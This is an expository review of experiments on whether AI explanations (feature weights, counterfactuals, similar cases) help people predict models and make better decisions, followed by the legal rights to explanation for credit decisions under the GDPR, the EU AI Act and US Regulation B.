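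The first two columns and the last two split the same answers in different ways. Only LIME's gain on income data and the prototypes' gain on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

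The prototype result does not isolate the effect of showing similar cases, because the network was designed around prototypes and participants also saw weights for the features that made the prototype similar. No group repeated the questions without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

A correct explanation may not help people predict what a model will do. For one film review, *Anchors* gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive result, but the test question replaced that word with "teary". The rule no longer applied, so it gave no information about the model's response to the changed review.

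Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME and the combination received the highest ratings, but higher ratings were not reliably associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, each extra point on the scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Why LIME helped with one question and SHAP with another

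Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, gave people two problems. The first was to predict whether the model's output would rise if a given feature rose. The second was to tell whether the training data was faulty because missing ages had been filled in with the average age. For this second problem, participants saw plots covering 1,000 people at once. Each explanation had 20 participants per problem, who practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more.

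| Explanation | What-if question | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69% | 48% |
| SHAP | 41% | 67% |
| GAM | 46% | 64% |
| None | 49% | 41% |

On the what-if question, people given SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM) did no better than guessing. A GAM is a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. In the loan example, taking debt's SHAP value of +4 to mean that more debt would help would give the wrong answer.

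People averaged 69% with LIME, but their accuracy varied widely. Some learned to use the weights and answered very accurately, while others did not. To test whether the explanations lacked the necessary information or people failed to use it, Chen and colleagues trained a program to answer the same questions from the same explanations. After 1,000 practice examples, it was right 99.7% of the time with LIME but only 64.9% with SHAP. So the people who did badly with LIME had the information they needed, whereas the SHAP explanations contained little that even the program could use.

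SHAP did better than LIME on the faulty data, the reverse of the what-if test. SHAP's values for many people show an odd pattern around the average age, whereas the program had trouble finding the fault from LIME's weights. A developer who chose LIME because of the what-if test would have had the wrong tool for checking the data.

### Learning a rule from counterfactuals

A prediction test can also measure whether people learn a rule they can apply after the explanations stop. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 people predicted whether an app would classify drinkers as over the legal limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach was full. Participants answered 40 practice questions, each followed by the correct answer, and then 40 test questions without feedback.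 During practice, each group saw a different kind of statement.

| Group | Example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit. | 63.6% |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units. | 61.4% |
| Control | John is over the limit. | 59.0% |

The percentages cover both practice and test. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it was about two extra correct answers in 40. The causal statement names one feature, much like the top entry in a list of feature weights. The experiment did not show that people learn more from counterfactuals than from such statements.

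People did prefer the counterfactuals. On scales from 8 to 40, the counterfactual group averaged 27.8 for satisfaction and 26.2 for trust, compared with 22.8 and 20.2 in the causal group. The control group fell in between on both.

The type of feature made more difference than the type of explanation. In all three groups, people improved between practice and test on gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not on units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues point out that existing counterfactual methods do not favour features with a few distinct values, although people find these features easier. In the loan example, "under 2 years in the job" may be easier to learn from than an exact number of years.

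### Do intervals work better than single values?

Röber and colleagues tested point and interval counterfactuals in a three-part experiment with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. Each person received either no explanation, SHAP weights, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would lower the AI's predicted price by 50,000.

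1. In 20 trials, participants saw the house, the AI's prediction and their assigned explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. In another 20, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw the correct answers and the explanation.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. In half of these trials, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

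In the second part, which tested directly how well people predicted the AI, no explanation made a significant difference. In the first part, only people with interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than people without explanations. On a standardised scale, intervals reduced the error by 0.164, point counterfactuals by 0.123 and SHAP weights by 0.097. In the third part, only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, and only when all the features were visible.

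Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the three types of explanation they tested, so their results do not support the abstract's claim that they "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations". The difference from the control group was significant for intervals and narrowly missed significance for point counterfactuals (p = 0.079), but that is not evidence that one is better than the other. The abstract also calls the design within-subjects, although each person tried only one condition rather than all of them.

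It is also doubtful that the better price estimates reflect a better understanding of the model, as Röber and colleagues suggest they do. Participants could see the AI's prediction during the first part, so they could have improved just by staying closer to it. That would fit the interval group's greater willingness to rely on the AI later. The second part tested understanding directly, and intervals brought no detectable benefit there. The experiment also cannot show whether the extra reliance was appropriate, because the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy.

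Men made larger errors than women on average and relied less on the AI. Education, age and experience with AI did not explain this. Confidence or attitudes to AI might, but the study did not measure them.

### What people wrongly read into explanations

A person can understand an explanation and still draw a false conclusion from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted disease risk and were readable by design, so every explanation was exactly true. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" about one statement that it settled and one that it left open.

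| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | An unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Map of results for two features | 85% | These two features matter most. |
| Overall importance of each feature | 68% | Raising an important feature raises the risk. |
| Counterfactual | 53% | The features it changes matter most. |
| The complete model | 50% | The feature at the top of the tree matters most. |

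People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

The two explanations that people understood best, the map and the importance chart, were also among the most misleading. With the importance chart, people who drew the unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't answer the question from the chart. The ranking of explanations is less certain than the general tendency, because each explanation was tested with different questions, and some questions may have been harder.

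The loan applicant could make the same mistake and conclude from the statement about two years in the job that time in the job matters most, although an income higher by 6 would also have led to a loan. A lender could add that other changes may also lead to a loan and that the statement does not rank the features. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating such limits explicitly, but did not test whether doing so helps.

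Participants who saw the complete models wrongly answered half the questions about information the models plainly showed, which qualifies Rudin's case for readable models. But these participants were laypeople using a seven-feature formula or a decision tree, and trained loan officers might do much better with a simpler formula.

### Language models as stand-in participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare only a few explanations. The program that Chen and colleagues trained can screen explanations for useful information, but it does not imitate the difficulties people have. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) used language models as a closer substitute for human participants. It gave adapted versions of five published experiments to 14 models that accept both text and images, and checked whether their results followed the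 human pattern.

Agreement was measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Human experiment | Average correlation | Lowest results |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in a recommended film | 0.76 | Mistral Small 3.2: 0.41 |
| Learning the blood-alcohol rule | 0.71 | Gemma 3 27B: −0.50 |
| Predicting income with AI advice | 0.67 | Nine models: 0.50 |
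| Improving a medical model | 0.57 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6: −0.50 |
| Willingness to follow loan advice | 0.51 | o4-mini: 0.15 |

The average over all five was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest, 0.31. The more capable GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, below GPT-5 mini, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it can stand in for people.

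These figures are less precise than they look, because the three middle experiments ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. Exact matches are better evidence. Eight of the 14 models put the blood-alcohol conditions in the human order, compared with two or three expected by chance, although related models may share tendencies. The last row instead measures whether a model's willingness to follow advice fell as the required change grew. People's willingness also tended to fall, but a higher figure in that row doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

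The human results are uncertain too. Kenny and colleagues treated the order "counterfactual, causal, control" as the correct answer for the blood-alcohol task, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. A new group of people might produce a different order, so a language model that ranks the three differently is not necessarily a bad stand-in for people. Kenny and colleagues also note that rankings are fragile when the differences between the human groups are small, as in the experiment on improving a medical model. In that experiment, some language models had trouble interpreting the information and using feedback.

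A task can also be too easy for a language model. In a second version of the advice experiment, the models classified short biographies so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their accuracy, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of the main comparison. For the blood-alcohol task, they replaced the well-known formula with invented rules and unnamed features so that the models could not answer from memory. This made the test fairer but less like the one people had taken.

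Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to narrow down a list of explanations before testing the best candidates on people. They suggest starting with about 100 responses per comparison and trying several families of models. With 100 responses, a model reproduced an average of 93% of the pairwise comparisons in its own full results. Collecting more responses makes a model's ranking steadier but does not bring it closer to the human ranking.

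## Which explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer could predict every output of the lender's model and still approve the wrong applicants. To measure the quality of decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers, show them a system's recommendations and count how many cases they get right. The share of right answers is the team accuracy. For yes-or-no decisions it equals

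team accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here a is the share of cases the system gets right. Underreliance, u, is the share of its correct recommendations that people overrule. Overreliance, o, is the share of its incorrect recommendations that people follow.

Suppose an officer judges 100 old applications for which the lender knows the right decision. The officer alone gets 76 right, and the system alone gets 80. The table shows what might happen when the officer sees the system's advice.

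| | Advice only | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |
| Team accuracy | 84% | 82% |

In both columns, the officer and the system together beat either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But the explanation makes the officer accept more advice of both kinds, and the loss on wrong recommendations outweighs the gain on right ones. If the system were right on 95 of the 100 applications, team accuracy at the same levels of reliance would be 88.5% without the explanation and 91.75% with it. The explanation would then look helpful, although the lender would do better still using the system alone. An experiment's result therefore depends partly on how often its system is wrong, and team accuracy alone can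 hide a rise in overreliance.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people decide better with a system that explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the systems in these experiments were much more accurate than the people, so people could improve just by agreeing with them more often. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people alone were right 46% of the time, the system alone 75%, and the two together 74%.

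Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people and chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the system's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that it is right. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the most influential words, and for logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the recommended answer. People who judged reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the system.

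For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 89% when they saw the system's confidence and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. No explanation significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so average accuracy changed little.

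Book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% when the system's recommendation was wrong. Most people could spot the system's mistakes about books without help, and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* suggests that seeing these mistakes taught them to rely on it less. The study also tested two changes to the explanations for reviews. One added the case for the opposite answer whenever the system's confidence was low, and the other replaced LIME's words with phrases a researcher picked by hand. Neither significantly improved team accuracy, so the poor quality of automatic explanations was probably not the main obstacle.

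### Feature weights or similar cases?

Highlighted words are a form of feature attribution, so these experiments said nothing about counterfactuals or similar cases. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four explanations:

- feature importance, which gives each feature one weight for the whole model
- feature contribution, which gives each feature a weight for the present case
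- nearest neighbours
- counterfactuals

Wang and Yin ran two experiments to test whether explanations helped people understand a model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. For each of 32 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with one kind of explanation or none, and then gave a final answer.

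In a pilot study, 83% of people felt they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. Feature contribution achieved the most of these aims for reoffending, while many of the explanations achieved none of them for forest cover. *Are Explanations Helpful?* found that counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the right predictions. The extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that feature contribution again did best for reoffending, even with a more complex model.

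A much smaller study produced the opposite ranking. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to judge either whether someone earned over $50,000 or which profession an online biography described. Participants judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the system's help while thinking aloud. Eight cases came with LIME's weights and eight with the two most similar cases from the training data. The system was right on 10 of the 16.

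| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| System alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with LIME's weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People shown LIME's weights made better decisions than alone when the system was right, but worse ones when it was wrong. Showing people similar cases also improved their decisions when the system was right, and didn't measurably worsen them when it was wrong.

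The counts in Chen and colleagues' results suggest where the gain came from. Each similar case included both the system's answer and the true one, so people could see whether the system had got it wrong. Participants saw similar cases beside a wrong recommendation 78 times.

| System's record on the two similar cases | Times seen | Times people overruled the system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 |
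| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 |

Two mistakes shown side by side never appeared with a right recommendation, so they were a strong warning. People also did more than copy the examples, since copying the true answer of the nearest case would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for biographies. They still had to decide whether the cases were similar enough.

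People could not get this warning from Wang and Yin's examples because, as Chen and colleagues point out, these were all cases that the model had classified correctly, always one from each class. Some examples may also not have been very similar to the case in question, because one had to come from each class.

The tasks and the participants differed too. Most people know something about salaries and professions, but few can tell from a table of terrain data which trees grow there. Chen and colleagues' participants were highly educated, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, so they may have been quicker than most to see what two mistakes implied. But someone who knows little about a subject can still notice that the system has failed on similar cases. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. This is weak evidence, because people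 selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway.

Wang and Yin's randomised experiments were far larger, so they are better evidence about the examples they tested. Chen and colleagues had 13 people per task and no group that saw the system's advice without an explanation. Some of the improvement over working alone could come from the advice or from seeing the cases a second time, although neither would explain why people did better than with LIME. The two sets of results are compatible if similar cases help mainly by exposing the system's mistakes.

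A lender could give this kind of warning about approvals but not about refusals. If the model recommends approving a loan, the lender can show the officer that it also recommended approving two similar applicants who then defaulted. If the model recommends a refusal, the lender has no repayment records to show for similar applicants who were refused.

As in the meal experiment, people's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. Eleven of Chen and colleagues' participants preferred the weights, ten preferred the similar cases, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred the weights had made better decisions with similar cases.

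### Counterfactuals and rules

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested all the main kinds of explanation on loan applications. They divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no help, one saw the system's recommendation, confidence and overall accuracy, and four saw this information with one of the following:

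- the three most similar past applications
- SHAP values
- a rule from *Anchors*
- three counterfactuals from DiCE

Participants judged eight practice applications with feedback, then accepted or rejected eight more without feedback. The system was right on five of the second eight. An answer counted as right if it matched the decision recorded in the data, whether or not the borrower later repaid.

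Cau and Spano predicted that SHAP values would produce the most accurate decisions. They set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and the results for SHAP (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) both missed it in the same analysis. The system's confidence had a much clearer effect, as high confidence more than tripled the odds that people agreed with the recommendation.

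The abstract nevertheless says that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy". This claim rests on an unplanned later analysis that separated the system's right recommendations from its wrong ones. On the usual reading of its coefficients, people with counterfactuals had about 2.4 times the odds of deciding correctly when the system was wrong, compared with people who had no help, and about the same odds when it was right. That pattern would be valuable because it means less overreliance, but Cau and Spano describe it as greater reliance on right recommendations. A new experiment designed to test for this pattern would have to confirm it.

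Similar cases brought no significant gain in this study. The table suggests a reason.

| Study | Similar cases shown | Could they expose a mistake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The two nearest, with the system's answer and the true one | Yes | Better than feature weights |
| Wang and Yin | One from each class, both classified correctly | No | No better than feature weights |
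| Cau and Spano | The three nearest, with the system's answer only | No | No significant gain |

Three studies with different tasks can't prove that this feature made the difference, but a designer could easily test it by showing the true outcomes to only one group.

Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment gives counterfactuals a little more support: people shown interval counterfactuals made better estimates than people shown no explanations. Professionals have been less receptive. *If it didn't happen why would I change my decision* describes sessions in which eight sitting US state judges thought aloud while using a tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The tool showed how its output would change if facts about the defendant were slightly different. The judges at first took these for real changes in the defendant's situation. Once they understood that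 the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the counterfactuals and did not alter their decisions. Eight judges are too few to represent the profession, but their objection makes sense because a judge has to decide about the actual defendant. Counterfactuals are more useful to someone who can still change the facts they describe.

In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples as explanations in a system that advised on insulin doses for people with diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than advice alone. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

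### Photographs and medical images

Similar cases are easier to take in as pictures than as rows of numbers. *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 320 lay participants and 11 experts saw a photograph with a system's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that colours the parts of the image that mattered most. Others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

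| Photographs | Confidence only | With three similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 72.44% | 76.08% |
| Dog breeds | 61.71% | 57.20% |

Showing people similar photographs helped them on ImageNet but hurt them on dog breeds. When the AI mislabels an everyday object, the similar photographs usually look obviously different from it. When the AI mislabels a dog, they probably show another breed that looks much the same to a layperson, so they seem to confirm the mistake. Heatmaps were less helpful than similar photographs on ImageNet, and they did not improve accuracy on dog breeds either.

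Doctors know more about diagnosis than most people know about dog breeds, but wrong advice has still sometimes misled them. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to identify the cause. Some of the AI recommendations they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

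| Help | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps were supposed to reveal the bias by highlighting parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant.

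A year later, Drew Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated system. The explanations either marked the relevant area or showed similar images from other patients. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. By the formula for team accuracy, marked areas would be better for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time. But physicians still followed about three-quarters of the wrong advice with either explanation. The result differs from that of Chen and colleagues, whose similar cases showed the system's past mistakes.

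### What the meta-analyses found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. Combining the studies' results reduces the influence of chance in any one of them. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the spread in accuracy among individuals. If that spread is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

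| Comparison | Effect size | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | yes |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 | yes |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | no |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | yes |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | yes |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. If accuracy scores have a spread of 10 points, adding an explanation improves accuracy by about 1 point on average, and by half a point in the most careful studies. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. We would expect such a small average effect if explanations often make people agree more with advice, whether it is right or wrong.

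Haag also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference, but the choice may still matter. Haag's three categories were feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, with rules from *Anchors* counted as counterfactuals. The example category didn't separate cases that expose the system's mistakes from cases that can't. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of help, as Chen and colleagues' participants did.

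*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examines when people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. It reanalyses 74 studies that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024, in which teams did worse on average than the better partner alone. It groups the results by whether participants learned the right answer after each case.

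| Explained advice | Effect size against the better partner | 95% interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Feedback made no clear difference when advice came without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the system is. This is plausible, but only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random. Studies with feedback may therefore differ from the others in many ways.

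The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They outperformed both the system and unaided people, but did just as well without explanations. An experiment that varied both feedback and explanations would separate their effects.

Feedback is also scarce in many jobs where people use decision-support systems. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A lender could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes.

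### Why do people follow wrong advice?

On one account, people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against the ease of accepting the recommendation, and often accept it without checking. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues supported this account in 2023 with five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to check or when a right answer paid more. Buçinca and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an interface can reduce overreliance by making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them decide first, although participants liked the most effective versions least.

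Effort can't be the only explanation, because Chen and colleagues' participants were thinking aloud, which made them pay attention, and LIME's weights still led them to accept more wrong advice. Chen and colleagues propose that feature weights disrupt people's own judgement. The highlights draw the eye to certain words before the reader has formed an opinion, and one participant complained that they made people "think less". Weights also raise questions that most people can't answer, such as whether age should count for twice as much as education, and this may make them doubt a correct judgement. In the income task, participants with LIME's weights gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one eight times, and in five of these cases they said they were unsure and deferred to the system.

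If this account is right, people should do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the explanation. The results from Buçinca and colleagues' interfaces fit that prediction. But everyone in Wang and Yin's experiments also answered first, and most explanations still helped them little on the unfamiliar task. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that what people say while deciding can't establish what caused the decision.

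A third account is that most explanations give people no way to verify the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a system that reports whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it runs through a wall. A list of feature weights doesn't allow a similar check of a prediction about reoffending. It describes how the model reached its answer, and a model can reach a wrong answer by sensible-looking steps.

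Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer.

| Explanation allows verification | Team beat both partners | Team did so, but also without explanations | Team did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Such a perfect division deserves some suspicion, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allow verification and could see the results when they did. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which makes the theory harder to refute. For instance, Chen and colleagues' similar cases gave people evidence about the system's reliability without proving any answer right or wrong, and the people and the system together did better than either alone.

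The account poses a problem for much of the research on surrogates. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a person judging one recommendation, since even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes the model. They cite experiments in which people made no better decisions with readable models than with opaque ones that had post-hoc explanations. If so, Rudin's case for readable models is stronger for developers and auditors, who need to know how a model works, than for a loan officer deciding one application.

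An explanation can also fail because it contains nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measured how much information about the correct answer a set of explanations could add to people's own answers. In an experiment on judging whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations added almost nothing, so even someone who used them perfectly would hardly have improved. In an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, which people find much harder, all three explanations reliably improved decisions. Designers could run a pilot without explanations to find out what people miss, then choose explanations that supply it.

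These accounts overlap. An explanation that allows quick verification also takes little effort to check, and people have less reason to doubt their own judgement if they can test the system's. The accounts differ in what a designer should do when a recommendation cannot be verified. For a loan, nothing in the application can prove that the borrower will repay, but the officer can still verify the facts behind the recommendation. If the counterfactual is that two years in the job would have led to a loan, the officer can check the applicant's start date, and a clerk's error there would be enough to overturn the refusal.

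## Which explanations help a person challenge or change a decision?

The refused loan applicant may want an explanation for any of the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues listed: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a better result later. One statement rarely serves all three. Suppose a clerk recorded the applicant's debt as 8 instead of 5. The correct figure would have raised the score to 20, enough for a loan. The counterfactual "with two years in the job, you would have got the loan" does not mention debt, so the applicant has no reason to check that entry and may wait a year unnecessarily. A plain list of the recorded values would let the applicant spot the error, and a counterfactual about debt would show that the error changed the decision.

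An applicant can also accept the data and challenge the rule. Somebody who has just finished their training might argue that a short time in the job should not count against them, but they have to know that it did. The counterfactual shows this, while the first loan surrogate hides it by giving time in the job no weight. An applicant who wants to argue that the lender treats similar people differently needs other people's cases, which the lender often can't share.

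### The right to an explanation in European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by solely automated means. In most such cases they can also ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Only recital 71, which is in the introduction and not the binding articles, mentions an explanation, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether companies owed one.

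The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. That information suggested her credit was good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient, and a second court asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

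The CJEU ruled that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form she can understand, and she must be able to tell which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

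That last point favours counterfactuals but does not require them. A single counterfactual may also be insufficient. The statement about two years in the job, for example, leaves out the fact that the lender also used income and debt. A safer answer would list the three features with their recorded values, then give the change in each that would have led to a loan: 6 more income, 3 less debt or one more year in the job.

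A surrogate is riskier under this ruling, because its weights describe an approximation of the model and the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. A lender could still use a surrogate to draft an explanation if it checked every statement against the model.

The dispute also involved similar cases. The Austrian court's expert wanted the firm to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check whether her score was consistent with them. That would have exposed other people's data. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that objects to disclosure because of other people's data or trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's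 rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access is not compatible with the GDPR.

The right covers only automated decisions, so a lender might argue that it doesn't apply because a loan officer signs every refusal. The CJEU limited this argument in an earlier ruling, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*. It held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score and a low one leads to refusal in almost all cases. The right can therefore apply when officers rely too heavily on the score, even if they sign every refusal.

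### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a second right, which also covers decisions made by people. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

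None of the three types of explanation describes the system's role in the decision. In the loan example, the applicant would need to know whether the officer saw the score before forming an opinion, and how often officers overrule it. A lender can answer the first question from its procedures and the second from its records, but it can't answer either by analysing the model.

The starting date of this right is unclear. A European Union regulation of July 2026 kept 2 August 2026 as the general date on which the AI Act applies, but postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows no change to Article 86, which is not in the postponed part. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that obligations the amendments do not address keep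 their original dates. However, the postponed part includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 no system formally has the high-risk status on which Article 86 depends. An applicant could reply that the legislature would have postponed the article if it had wanted to.

For high-risk systems introduced before the postponed rules take effect, the amended Article 111 says that the Act binds operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. On that wording, a private lender could keep using an old, unchanged scoring model after 2027 without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although its duties under the GDPR would remain. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2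 August 2030.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to either send the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

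These notices resemble a short feature attribution without the numbers. The commentary lets the lender write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short or by how much. For the loan applicant, "length of employment" would be a good prompt to check the recorded start date, but it would not reveal that the threshold is two years.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant, using invented averages.

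| Feature | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 42 | −2 | 55 | −15 |
| Debt | −16 | −20 | +4 | −24 | +8 |
| Time in job | −10 | 0 | −10 | −3 | −7 |

The main reason is time in the job under the first method and income under the second. The first method is more useful to someone who wants a loan, because it shows how they differ from the people who barely got one. The second has the same structure as SHAP with all applicants as the reference group.

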